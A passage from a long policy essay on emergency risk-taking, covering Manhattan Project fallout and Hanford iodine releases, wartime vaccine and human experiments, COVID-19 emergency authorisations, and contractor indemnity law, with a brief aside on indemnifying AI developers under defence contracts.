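About three hours after the explosion, a monitor measured 20 roentgens an hour, above the limit, in a canyon about 20 miles northeast of the test site. Hoffman ordered no evacuation because he believed the most contaminated areas were uninhabited. But the Ratliffs, a couple with a young grandson, lived about a mile from the canyon, and the project's doctors did not find them until the next day. The doctors decided not to move them for the time being because the radiation at the house was relatively low.

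Louis Hempelmann, one of the doctors, estimated the family's exposure at 49.4 roentgens over six weeks. That was about two-thirds of the 75-roentgen limit, though Carr calls it "far below" the limit. The estimate did not include what they swallowed, and rain on the evening after the test had washed fallout into their drinking water. Their dogs developed sores, and the government later bought 75 cattle, some with radiation burns, from two ranches.

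The headquarters in Albuquerque also failed to direct the monitoring teams, and one of its members told monitors they were wasting their time. Hoffman's monitors were collecting evidence for possible lawsuits, and Hoffman had orders to keep signed notes in case he had to testify. Decades later Hempelmann said, "We were just damn lucky."

Oppenheimer had expected the test to expose nobody outside the site to a measurable dose. The National Cancer Institute published the most detailed study of the consequences in 2020, after seven years of work. It estimated that among about 580,000 people living in New Mexico at the time, the fallout would eventually cause 80 to 530 thyroid cancers, 210 to 460 other solid cancers and at most about 10 leukaemias. Because the same people would develop roughly 183,000 solid cancers without the fallout, most of the extra cases would be impossible to identify.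 The institute warned that the doses were too uncertain for firm estimates, but the likely total is in the hundreds.

### Hanford's margins and its iodine

The project treated its plutonium factory more cautiously. Groves's staff looked for a site with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles of the dangerous area, and with room for a workers' village at least 10 miles away and upwind. They found one at Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington State. To clear the site, the government ordered about 1,500 residents to leave their homes and farms.

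DuPont, the chemical company that built and ran the plant, also worked more carefully than the rest of the project. Groves had skipped pilot plants for separating uranium, but DuPont first built a small reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The reactor had three sets of control rods, and as a backup the operators could pour small balls of neutron-absorbing boron steel into channels in it.

The physicists who designed the Hanford reactors asked for about 1,500 fuel channels. DuPont's engineers, who preferred to allow for unexpected problems, increased the number to 2,004, although some of the physicists considered this a waste of time. In September 1944 the first reactor started up, ran for some hours, lost power and stopped. The next day its power recovered, then fell again.

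The cause was xenon-135, a gas that forms in the fuel when another fission product decays. It absorbs neutrons extremely well, so *k* fell below 1 as the xenon built up. With the reactor stopped, half of the xenon decayed about every nine hours, until the reaction could start again. The effect had been too small to notice in the Oak Ridge reactor, which ran at much lower power. DuPont's engineers overcame it by putting fuel in the extra channels, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945, according to Reed.

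The extra channels saved the project a long delay. They protected the supply of plutonium rather than the people of Washington State, because the shutdown caused by xenon was safe. This is good evidence that a generous margin can be worth having in an emergency, but it does not show that DuPont or Groves put safety ahead of production.

Their handling of iodine-131 suggests that they did not always do so. This radioactive form of iodine escaped from the chimneys when workers dissolved the used fuel to extract plutonium. It settles on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children. Half of it decays every eight days, so storing the fuel for 90 days instead of 40 would leave about one-seventieth as much. Project managers wanted plutonium quickly and used short storage times.

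A later government-funded reconstruction estimated that Hanford released about 685,000 curies of iodine-131 from 1944 to 1947, most of it in 1945. By comparison, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 released about 15 curies. The operators at Hanford tried to dissolve fuel when the wind would disperse the gas, but they did not tell the people downwind about the releases. Those people learned the scale of the releases only when the Department of Energy opened its files in 1986.

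The harm is uncertain. A federally funded study of about 3,400 people who had lived near Hanford as children reported in 2002 that thyroid disease was no more common among those with higher estimated doses. The researchers had to estimate the doses from memories of how much milk people had drunk decades earlier, so the study could have missed a small effect.

### Urgency, ignorance or secrecy

The table sets out how each case involved accepting more risk, using the four kinds described at the start, and what best explains it.

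| Case | Kind of acceptance | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago pile | Bypassing people who could refuse | Urgency |
| Critical experiments | A higher acceptance threshold, mostly for the experimenters' own lives | Urgency at first, then habit |
| Trinity | All four: high exposure limits, a weak forecast, residents who did not know, and harm to ranching families | Urgency for the date, secrecy for the silence |
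| Hanford | Harm shifted onto people downwind, who did not know | Urgency for the releases, secrecy for the silence |

Ignorance is the weakest explanation for the risks taken. Nobody foresaw the full effect of xenon, and the fallout forecast was partly an honest mistake. But Wilson and Fermi had seen the danger of stacking metal by hand, and the doctors knew about radiation sickness when they set the limits for Trinity. The physicists knew least when they built the first reactor, and their work on it was among the most careful.

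Urgency is a better explanation, but the deadline was not always military. Compton feared a German bomb, while Groves's deadline for Trinity was a diplomatic conference, held when Japan could no longer win. If urgency explained everything, the risks should have fallen once the war ended. Hanford's iodine releases did drop steeply after 1945 as operators stored the fuel for longer, but Los Alamos did not change how it handled plutonium until a second man had died.

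Secrecy best explains why the public knew nothing, but it is only a partial excuse. It does not explain why Compton kept his plan from Groves, who was in charge of keeping the secrets. The Army could also have warned the ranchers without revealing the bomb. The gas-shell story was ready, and officials could have used it to tell people to stay indoors and not drink rainwater.

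## Medical trials and vaccines in war and pandemic

Medicine's safety rules are written down, so it is easier to see which ones a government relaxed in an emergency. A new vaccine normally goes through three phases of trials. In phase 1, researchers check for obvious harm in a few dozen volunteers. In phase 2, they test doses and immune responses in hundreds of people. In phase 3, they give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, chosen at random, and count how many in each group fall ill. A regulator then reviews the results and inspects the factory.

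The rules were looser in the 1940s. Since 1938, American law had required evidence that a new drug was safe, but it did not require evidence that the drug worked until 1962.

### The yellow fever vaccine of 1942

In 1940 the US Army expected to send troops to the tropics and wanted to protect them from yellow fever, a viral disease spread by mosquitoes. That year an epidemic in Sudan, close to the fighting in Africa, made 15,000 people ill and killed more than 1,500. The Rockefeller Foundation, a private charity whose New York laboratory had developed a vaccine, offered to supply it free. *Jaundice in Army Personnel in the Western Region of the United States* (Sawyer, Meyer and colleagues, 1944) reports that the laboratory distributed over 7 million doses between January 1941 and April 1942.

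The vaccine contained a live, weakened virus grown in hens' eggs. Because the virus dies quickly in water, the makers suspended it in human serum, the liquid part of blood, pooled from many donors. Some donors carried hepatitis B, a liver virus that nobody had yet identified and that can survive the heat treatment the makers relied on. One donor had had jaundice, a sign of liver disease, a year earlier. His 250 millilitres of serum could have gone into 250,000 doses.

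Jaundice appeared two to five months after the injection. By the time doctors noticed an outbreak in March 1942, the laboratory had issued about 2.3 million doses to the Army. The Surgeon General stopped the vaccine on 15 April. Thomas, Lorenzetti and Spragins (2013), in *Mortality and Morbidity Among Military Personnel and Civilians During the 1930s*, report 49,233 cases and 84 deaths among American troops in 1942. Counts covering shorter periods give 28 and 62 deaths.

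Many more people caught the virus without falling ill. *A serologic follow-up of the 1942 epidemic of post-vaccination hepatitis* (1987) tested 597 veterans and found antibodies to hepatitis B in 97% of those who had become jaundiced, 76% of those who had received the suspect vaccine and stayed well, and 13% of those who had received a later vaccine without serum. It estimated that about 330,000 people may have been infected.

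Several warnings preceded the American disaster. In 1885 a German doctor reported that 191 of 1,289 shipyard workers had developed jaundice after a smallpox vaccination made with human lymph. By 1938 British doctors had seen 89 cases among 3,100 people vaccinated against yellow fever. In 1939 and 1940, three batches of yellow fever vaccine in Brazil caused more than 1,000 cases and at least 32 deaths. The Brazilian laboratory then stopped using serum. *The 1942 Massive Contamination of Yellow Fever Vaccine* blames the disaster on arrogance, arguing that scientists in New York distrusted a warning from a "less developed" country.

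Sawyer and colleagues give a different explanation. Wilbur Sawyer directed the Rockefeller division that made the vaccine, so he had reason to defend it, but some of the evidence supports him. Brazil's new vaccine, made without serum, caused an outbreak of encephalitis (brain inflammation) in 1941, and vaccination there stopped for several months. Researchers later traced the outbreak to a change in the virus, not the lack of serum, but the New York laboratory could not have been sure of that at the time. Colombia had vaccinated about 600,000 people with a serum vaccine and reported no jaundice. The New York laboratory had made experimental batches without serum, but it judged a general switch without a field trial "too risky" while orders were so heavy. British scientists had described the jaundice themselves and still used serum until January 1943, so American arrogance cannot be the whole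 explanation.

John Marr and John Cathey call the American decision prudent in *Mischaracterization of a Misadventure = Misinformation*, published in JPHMP Direct. They also write, incorrectly, that only one batch was contaminated. Thomas and colleagues list nine highly contaminated batches, which caused 23,664 cases from 433,080 doses.

The decision to vaccinate all troops is harder to defend than the difficult choice between the two vaccines. In January 1941 the Army had ordered vaccination only for troops in the tropical parts of the Americas. After Pearl Harbor it extended the order to all troops, because it did not know where they would have to fight. The Army's medical history records no cases of yellow fever among them and no appreciable exposure. A narrower programme would have infected far fewer people, and with a slower one the Army might have discovered the first bad batches before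 it used the rest. The laboratory later made its batches smaller and held back half of each for three months, in case the first half caused jaundice.

### Mustard gas and plutonium

The yellow fever vaccine was meant to protect the soldiers who received it, but two other wartime programmes deliberately exposed people to poisons for the benefit of others.

Mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs, caused almost 400,000 casualties in the First World War, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Veterans at Risk* (1993). American commanders feared that Germany or Japan would use it, and wanted protective clothing and ointments for their troops. Researchers used more than 60,000 servicemen as test subjects. Many only had a drop of the chemical placed on their arms, but at least 4,000 entered gas chambers or crossed contaminated ground. The men in the chambers wore the clothing being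 tested and went in repeatedly, for an hour or more each time, until their skin reddened, a sign that the gas was getting through.

Some of the men in the mustard gas tests were so badly injured that they needed a month of treatment. Doctors had known since at least 1933 that mustard gas could cause lasting illness, yet nobody followed up the men's health. Officers told them never to reveal the tests, and most kept the secret for over 40 years. When some of them sought compensation, there was often no record that they had taken part. The Institute of Medicine found that the gas could cause lung and skin cancer and chronic lung disease. The Army wanted protective clothing quickly because of the threat of gas warfare, but that threat does not explain why nobody examined the men after 1945.

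The plutonium injections were much smaller in scale. Workers on the Manhattan Project were handling a new metal that could lodge in their bones, and the project's doctors needed to estimate how much a worker had absorbed. They could measure plutonium in urine and faeces but did not know what share of the absorbed amount this represented. According to the Nuclear Museum, doctors at hospitals in four cities injected patients with known amounts between 1945 and 1947 to find out.

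Doctors injected 18 people with plutonium, including a four-year-old boy. The patients could expect no medical benefit, and with perhaps one exception nobody told them what they were receiving. There is no clear evidence that the plutonium killed any of them. The justification was the safety of workers in an urgent war project, but 15 of the 18 injections came after Japan had surrendered.

*The AEC's Reaction* (1995), by President Bill Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how the injections alarmed senior officials at the civilian Atomic Energy Commission when it took over in January 1947. They decided to keep the injections secret, evidently for reasons not directly related to national security. An April 1947 memorandum told officials to withhold documents on human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

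Even without the rules that came later, doctors in the 1940s knew that they should ask for consent. In October 1942 Alfred Richards, who chaired the federal committee for wartime medical research, wrote that risky experiments should use only volunteers who had heard the risks explained and signed a statement. The committee was discussing a study of gonorrhoea, a disease that was keeping thousands of soldiers from duty. The government could therefore insist on consent in the middle of the war, and the doctors in the plutonium experiments ignored a standard that other wartime researchers were discussing.

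### The epidemic that never came

In early 1976 a new strain of influenza spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, and killed one of them. Tests suggested that it had infected more than 200 soldiers, so it was clearly passing from person to person. It resembled the virus then thought to have caused the 1918 pandemic. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) is a first-hand account by David Sencer, who directed the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Donald Millar, who ran its vaccination campaign.

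Manufacturers made the vaccine using an established method for flu vaccines, and researchers tested it on more than 5,000 people before the campaign began in October, which was more testing than a normal seasonal flu vaccine received. But the evidence of a threat was weak, since nobody found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix.

Vaccination stopped in December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine. Doctors had reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. In 1979 Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at the CDC counted 532 patients who had developed it after vaccination, 32 of whom died. They estimated that the vaccine had caused slightly less than one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, a rate that a trial of 5,000 people had almost no chance of detecting.

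A break-even calculation suggests that the original fear could have justified this harm. If a pandemic would have killed 1 in 1,000 of the 45 million without vaccination, a vaccine that prevented 70% of those deaths would have saved about 31,500 lives. Even if the vaccine caused all 32 deaths, a chance of such a pandemic above roughly 1 in 1,000 would have made the campaign worthwhile, and few experts in March 1976 would have put the chance lower.

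But the government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to favour this. Sencer objected that influenza could cross the country faster than health workers could vaccinate people. That was a good reason to prepare in the spring, but by October, after months without an outbreak, the case for waiting was much stronger. The plan did not specify what evidence would be enough to halt it.

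*The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006) describes how strongly memories of the 1918 pandemic influenced officials. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* mentions other problems that damaged the 1976 vaccination campaign, including a manufacturer that produced the wrong strain, a dispute over who would pay for injuries, and a cluster of deaths among elderly people in Pittsburgh that followed vaccination but may have been unrelated to it.

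### How emergency use authorisation works

In 2004, after the 2001 anthrax attacks, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American medicines regulator, a general power to allow unlicensed products in an emergency. The procedure for COVID-19 had six steps.

1. The health secretary determined on 4 February 2020 that the new coronavirus was a public health emergency with the potential to threaten national security or Americans' health.
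2. On 27 March he declared that this emergency justified the use of unlicensed drugs and vaccines.
3. A company or government agency asked the FDA to authorise a particular product and submitted its evidence.
4. The FDA checked that the disease was serious, that it was reasonable to believe the product "may be effective", that the known and potential benefits outweighed the known and potential risks, and that no adequate licensed alternative was available.
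5. If the product passed, the FDA authorised it with conditions. Those giving it had to tell recipients that it was unlicensed and that they could refuse it, and had to report serious side effects.
6. The authorisation lasted until the FDA revoked it or the health secretary ended the declaration.

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a drug that "may be effective", a much lower standard of proof than a licence requires. On 28 March 2020 it authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Donald Trump had promoted, for COVID-19 based on laboratory work and small studies. It revoked the authorisation on 15 June, after larger trials found no benefit.

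The FDA held vaccines to a higher standard because hundreds of millions of healthy people would receive them. In June 2020 guidance, it asked for a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases in a placebo-controlled trial. The lower bound of the confidence interval also had to be above 30%, so that a lucky result in a small trial would not be enough.

### The dispute over two months

The FDA also had to decide how long companies should watch their volunteers for side effects. It expected at least six months for a full licence, but proposed a median of two months after the final dose for an emergency authorisation. This meant that at least half the volunteers would have to be watched for two months or more after that dose.

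Two FDA vaccine officials, Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, defended requiring two months of follow-up in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2020. Vaccine side effects generally begin within six weeks, as most of the Guillain-Barré cases had in 1976. Two months would also be long enough to show whether protection lasted beyond the initial immune response. They worried that an early authorisation could ruin the trials, because volunteers in the placebo groups might leave to get the vaccine.

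White House officials objected to the guidance and held it up. With a presidential election due on 3 November, the required two months of follow-up made an authorisation before the vote practically impossible. On 6 October the FDA put the requirement in briefing papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. The White House then cleared the guidance, and Trump called it a "political hit job". Some of the advisers thought two months was too short.

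The rule probably caused only a short delay. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine worked, and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once they had enough safety data. The delay was 11 days, perhaps more, since Pfizer had also dropped an earlier analysis of the first 32 cases. COVID-19 was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day by then, so even 11 days mattered. But the first doses were scarce, and an earlier start would have protected only a small part of the population.

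Even with longer follow-up, Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial would have been too small to find the rarest side effects. About 22,000 people received the vaccine. If it had caused one extra case of an illness per 100,000 people, as the 1976 swine flu vaccine did, only about 0.2 extra cases would have been expected among them. In April 2021 American officials paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million recipients. Only widespread use could reveal a risk that small, so the FDA relied on reports from doctors after authorisation.

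European regulators faced similar pressure. The European Medicines Agency reviewed data as the companies produced them instead of waiting for a complete application. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December under a temporary emergency rule. After complaints from Germany, the European agency moved its meeting forward from 29 to 21 December. It then recommended a *conditional marketing authorisation*, a one-year renewable licence that obliged the company to finish its trials. The regulators disagreed about procedure and dates, but all waited for the same phase 3 results.

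### Sputnik V

On 11 August 2020 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia's health ministry had registered Sputnik V, a vaccine from the state-run Gamaleya Institute. Its developers had tested it on 76 volunteers, without a placebo group. The ministry registered it under an emergency decree from April and required further trials. The day before the announcement, Russia's association of clinical trial organisations had asked the ministry to wait for phase 3, which began in September.

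| Vaccine | Decision | Evidence available at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | Registered in Russia, 11 August 2020 | 76 volunteers in two small studies, no placebo group |
| Pfizer–BioNTech | Authorised in the US, 11 December 2020 | 43,548 volunteers; 8 cases with the vaccine, 162 with placebo |
| Moderna | Authorised in the US, 18 December 2020 | 30,420 volunteers; 11 cases with the vaccine, 185 with placebo |

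Sputnik V turned out to work. Interim results published in *The Lancet* in February 2021 gave an efficacy of 91.6%, based on 16 cases among 14,964 people who received the vaccine and 62 among 4,902 who received a placebo. Outside scientists found inconsistencies in the published numbers and asked for the underlying data, which the developers did not release. The European Medicines Agency began a review in March 2021 but never authorised the vaccine.

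The result doesn't make the August decision sound. The small studies showed that volunteers produced antibodies, but nobody yet knew what level of antibodies prevented disease, and with only 76 volunteers the studies could easily have missed a serious side effect that struck 1 in 100. The practical danger was smaller than the announcement implied, because Russia did not begin mass vaccination until December, though even then it had no published phase 3 results. Early registration may also have hurt confidence. In a February 2021 poll by the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, 62% of Russians said they were unwilling to take the vaccine.

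### Faster trials and weaker trials

The American vaccines reached the public in under a year mainly because companies and governments did several things at once. Moderna gave its first volunteer a dose on 16 March 2020 and started phase 3 on 27 July, before it had finished following the earlier volunteers. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, spent billions of dollars on factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. If a vaccine had failed its trial, the government would have lost the money and discarded the doses. Most of the extra risk was therefore financial, although the phase 3 volunteers took part when less was known about the vaccine than usual.

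Widespread infection also made the trials faster. A vaccine trial ends when enough people have fallen ill, and Moderna planned for 151 cases. If 1% of 15,000 people on placebo fall ill in two months, that is 150 cases. At a tenth of that infection rate, reaching the same number would take 20 months.

In 1942 the US Army vaccinated millions of people against yellow fever before delayed side effects could appear, and it had no placebo group or planned follow-up to detect them. The 1976 swine flu vaccine was better tested, but the evidence that anyone needed it was weak. Russia registered Sputnik V before its main trial, which saved about four months on paper but little time in practice.

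Several things helped the FDA resist pressure over the two-month rule. It had told the companies what it expected before they had results, so officials could not easily lower the requirement unnoticed. The companies also had reason to support the FDA, since a harmful vaccine could ruin them even though the law protected them from most lawsuits. On 8 September nine chief executives promised to seek authorisation only after a phase 3 trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's vaccine centre, had said in August that he would resign if the agency approved an unsafe or ineffective vaccine.

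In Russia, a state institute developed the vaccine, a state investment fund paid for and marketed it, and a government ministry registered it. The trial organisations that objected had no power to stop them.

Independence alone was not enough, however. On 23 August 2020 the FDA, under the same law, authorised blood plasma from recovered COVID-19 patients without a randomised trial showing that it worked. Trump had accused the agency of delay the day before. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefit at a White House press conference and apologised the next day. The agency had not publicly committed in advance to requiring a randomised trial for plasma.

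## Legal waivers, indemnities and exceptions that outlast the emergency

Several American laws change who pays when urgent work goes wrong, including the one that protected COVID-19 vaccine makers from most lawsuits. *Immunity* stops injured people from suing. With an *indemnity*, they can still sue, but the government promises to pay for harm that a contractor causes. A *waiver* officially excuses someone from following a rule in a given case. A Pentagon board created in 2026 can grant waivers for AI projects.

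### Indemnities for dangerous work

American officials cannot normally promise money that Congress has not provided, so a promise to pay for accidents of any size needs a law that permits it. In the First War Powers Act, passed eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress let the president exempt war agencies from the usual contract laws when this would help the war effort.

*Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021) explains that the Manhattan Project often indemnified its contractors against the radioactive, toxic and explosive hazards of nuclear materials because the contractors could not buy ordinary insurance. In a memoir quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial* (2025), Groves wrote that the government had to take responsibility for any damage from DuPont's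 work because the hazards were "entirely unpredictable and unprecedented". Secrecy also ruled out normal insurance.

Indemnities can last for decades. In November 1940 DuPont agreed to build and run a chemical plant for the Army in West Virginia, and the government promised to cover losses "of any kind whatsoever" unless senior managers were at fault. In 1984 federal officials proposed the site for a clean-up, and DuPont spent $1.3 million on legal and consulting fees as a result. In *E.I. du Pont de Nemours and Company, Inc. v. United States* (2004), the Federal Circuit ruled that the government had to pay, even though Congress had not passed the clean-up law until 1980. The court relied on a 1944 law for settling war contracts, which had allowed the government to renew its promise in 1946.

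In 1958, Congress replaced the wartime power over contracts with Public Law 85-804, which applies to agencies with work connected to national defence. The law's text limits its use to a declared national emergency and the six months afterwards. President Dwight Eisenhower put it into effect through *Executive Order 10789* (1958), citing an emergency that Truman had declared in 1950 during the Korean War, although the fighting had stopped in 1953. A 1971 amendment let agencies indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear" risks with no budget limit.

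"National defence" can be a broad category. In 2014, President Barack Obama extended the law to the American aid agency so that it could indemnify contractors exposed to Ebola in Africa, according to the Brennan Center's *Presidential Power*.

A law firm's comparison of old and new procurement rules, Schwabe's *FAR Part 50* (2025), sets out how a contractor gets an indemnity:

1. The contractor defines the unusually hazardous risk and lists its insurance.
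2. A contracting officer confirms that the risk could cost more than the available insurance would cover, that an indemnity would help national defence, and that the contractor is following the government safety rules that apply.
3. The head of the agency approves or refuses the request.
4. The agency writes the definition of the risk into the contract.

If an accident follows, the government pays for what insurance does not cover, even when the contractor was negligent. If the contractor's senior managers engaged in deliberate misconduct, it loses protection for damage to its own property and for claims by the government, but the executive order still protects it against claims by injured outsiders. This helps the victims get paid, but it also spares the contractor some of the cost of the misconduct.

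The codified procurement rules, *Subpart 50.1* (2026), forbid agencies from using the law in a way that "encourages carelessness and laxity". The revised text in *FAR Overhaul*, posted in August 2025, omits this ban. The FAR Council's *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025) describes the overhaul as an effort to use plain language and remove content that no statute requires. The Commerce Department (2025) adopted the revised rules effective 15 January 2026. The change may affect few decisions, since agency heads already had wide discretion, but officials no longer have an explicit instruction to consider carelessness, the main danger of indemnities.

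DuPont's record suggests that this danger is real but limited. The company had an indemnity at Hanford and still insisted on wider engineering margins than the physicists wanted. An indemnity removes the fear of lawsuits, but a company may still care about its reputation and its own workers. The indemnity also has little to do with whether managers will accept harm to strangers who don't know about it, as Hanford's iodine releases showed.

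Agencies seldom refuse requests that reach the final stage. According to a letter in the Congressional Record (1996), the Defense Department approved 35 actions under Public Law 85-804 in 1995 and denied two. The 37 cases included other contract relief as well as indemnities, and officials may have discouraged weak requests earlier.

In 1957 Congress gave nuclear contractors a law of their own, the Price-Anderson Act, because companies were reluctant to enter the industry without protection. The act limits their liability and guarantees money for victims. Brown, writing for a group of energy contractors, argues that without the act the government might have to hire less competent firms that have too little money to be worth suing. Congress considered withdrawing protection in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but in 1988 it added civil and criminal penalties instead. The power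 to grant new indemnities under the act is temporary and has lapsed more than once, but Congress has kept renewing it, most recently until 2065.

### Immunity and orders to produce

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the health secretary grant immunity to people who make, distribute or administer drugs, vaccines and medical devices against a public health threat. A credible risk of a future emergency is enough. People can sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which is very hard to prove. Other injured people can apply to a federal compensation fund, but by 2025 it had received more than 13,000 COVID-19 claims and paid fewer than 100.

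The government ended the COVID-19 public health emergency in May 2023, but in December 2024 the health secretary extended the immunity for COVID-19 products to the end of 2029. There was some reason to continue it, because companies were still making and updating vaccines. But the immunity was originally needed because new products had to be distributed before anyone had long experience with them, and most of that need had passed.

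The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president order companies to put government work first. Section 707 says that nobody is liable for damages that result from obeying such an order. The Justice Department has argued that this protects a company only against customers whose orders it delayed, which would leave people injured by the company's product free to sue.

Two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, asked the government to reimburse them after they settled claims by veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. In *Hercules, Inc. et al. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court refused, because the government had never expressly promised an indemnity and the Defense Production Act did not imply one. According to Route Fifty's *Supreme Court rules agencies need not protect contractors* (1996), one of the companies had taken the work only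 under threat of compulsion. Justice Stephen Breyer thought the result unfair. The case gives any company facing a government order a strong reason to ask for a written indemnity first.

| Law | Who invokes it | What it covers | Would it reach an AI developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First War Powers Act (1941) | The president, through war agencies | Almost any contract term, including an indemnity | No, because Public Law 85-804 has replaced its power over contracts |
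| Public Law 85-804 (1958) | The head of an agency with defence work | Harm from a risk that the contract defines as unusually hazardous | Probably, under a defence contract |
| PREP Act (2005) | The health secretary | Injuries from medical products used against a health threat | Only for a medical use, such as diagnostic software |
| Defense Production Act, section 707 (1950) | A company that has obeyed an order under the act | Damages that result from obeying, though how far this goes is disputed | Yes, but perhaps only against customers whose work it delayed |

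DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon had awarded four technology companies contracts worth up to $200 million each for advanced AI. Public Law 85-804 does not limit "unusually hazardous" to physical materials, so a defence secretary could agree to a definition that included loss of control of an AI system. The AI developer would have to follow applicable government safety rules, but this condition would be weak while the United States has few binding federal rules for advanced AI. The agency could strengthen it by writing its own safety requirements into the contract.

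A government indemnity would be worthless after a catastrophe that killed everyone. After a smaller disaster, it would help compensate victims whom a bankrupt developer could not pay. Its effect on safety would depend on what the government demanded in return.

### Why courts rarely stop a dangerous experiment

People who fear an experiment would rather stop it than collect damages afterwards, but American law makes it hard to stop one run by a federal agency. Johnson traces the problem to sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the government without its consent. Congress gave partial consent in two 1946 laws, before the government ran research on today's scale.

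The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim money for harm caused by government employees. It does not let courts halt an activity in advance, and it exempts policy judgments, including decisions about whether an experiment is safe enough. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review agencies' decisions, but Congress designed it mainly for making regulations and deciding individual cases. Johnson thinks its general clauses could support a suit against a dangerous experiment, though they are vague enough for a judge to avoid the question.

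As a result, agencies can hold private companies to stricter standards than their own laboratories. Johnson notes that the Environmental Protection Agency and the FDA often act when a company's product has a 1 in a million chance of killing one person. Before the Brookhaven collider started up in 2000, its safety reviewers used one model to estimate that the chance of making a dangerous particle was at most 1 in 10,000, which they called "a comfortable margin of error". That figure would probably not have reassured a regulator, though the reviewers also had other arguments for the collider's safety.

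Even a court willing to hear such a case would struggle to decide it. In an earlier article, Johnson examines lawsuits against the Large Hadron Collider, a larger machine near Geneva that some people feared would create a black hole. By 2009, no court had ruled on the science. An American court had dismissed one suit for lack of jurisdiction, and CERN, the international laboratory that runs the collider, had immunity in its host countries.

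A judge asked to halt a project usually weighs the harm of stopping it against the harm of letting it continue, allowing for how likely each is. If the alleged harm is the end of the world, even a tiny probability could outweigh almost any benefit, so anyone with a frightening theory could stop any project. But if the judge defers to the experts, the decision is left to physicists whose careers may depend on the experiment.

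Johnson suggests that judges examine how the physicists reached their conclusion, asking whether the theory is well established, whether the safety work contains mistakes, and whether the people who did it had reason to want a particular answer. This seems practical, since judges already assess the competence and motives of expert witnesses. It might have exposed weaknesses in the review of Trinity, but residents could not sue over a test they had never heard of. Examining a secret programme this way would require a judge or panel with security clearance and the power to act without a complaint.

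### After the fear of a German bomb

People who knew about a project and doubted it could not always stop it either. By early 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany had no large-scale atomic programme, but Groves wanted firmer proof and sent a team called Alsos to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In late November 1944 its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read captured papers in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and could not build one soon. Alsos confirmed this in April 1945, when it seized uranium and a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

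Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the project because he feared a German bomb. Late in 1944, James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that the Germans had given up trying to build one. Rotblat asked to leave, and left in December. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was going.

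In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the bomb would work before debating its use. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. This is one man's recollection after forty years, but Oppenheimer also testified in 1954 that Los Alamos had never worked harder than after the German surrender.

The war with Japan was a serious reason to continue work on the bomb. In September 1944, two months before the discovery in Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. About 12,000 Americans died in the battle for Okinawa between April and June 1945, along with far more Japanese soldiers and civilians. The United States planned to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu on 1 November. Anyone who expected the bomb to prevent that invasion had a strong case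 for finishing the bomb.

Japan was not close to building an atomic bomb, so the Americans were no longer in a race. They could have delayed Trinity by a few weeks and still had time before the planned invasion, although people were dying across Asia while the war went on. Groves's diplomatic deadline better explains the date of the test. The money already spent added to the pressure. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who ran the office coordinating war production, warned Roosevelt that the project would face relentless investigation if it failed.

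The strongest reason for accepting danger had therefore disappeared nearly eight months before Trinity, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test. In June 1945 some scientists in Chicago questioned the planned use of the bomb, but the project's leaders do not seem to have asked whether risks accepted out of fear of Hitler were still acceptable against Japan.

### A deliberate release in peacetime

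In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to estimate how much plutonium the Soviets were making. Plutonium plants give off radioactive gases, so the Air Force needed a known release to test its detectors. The operators at Hanford released radioactive gases for this purpose on the night of 2 December 1949.

Operators at the Hanford plant normally stored used fuel for at least 90 days before dissolving it. For the test later called the Green Run, they dissolved fuel after only 16 days, when it contained about 600 times as much iodine-131 as it would have after 90. They also did not use the equipment that removed iodine from the gas. The test released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, about twice what the planners had intended. Poor weather kept much of the gas near the ground, and monitors found contamination on vegetation at up to 400 times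 the limit then in force.

The release was little more than 1% of the iodine Hanford released from 1944 to 1947, so it probably did much less harm than the plant's wartime work. But it was deliberate and took place in peacetime, whereas the wartime releases were a by-product of making plutonium quickly. The intelligence might have been valuable, but officials again did not tell the people downwind.

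### Castle Bravo

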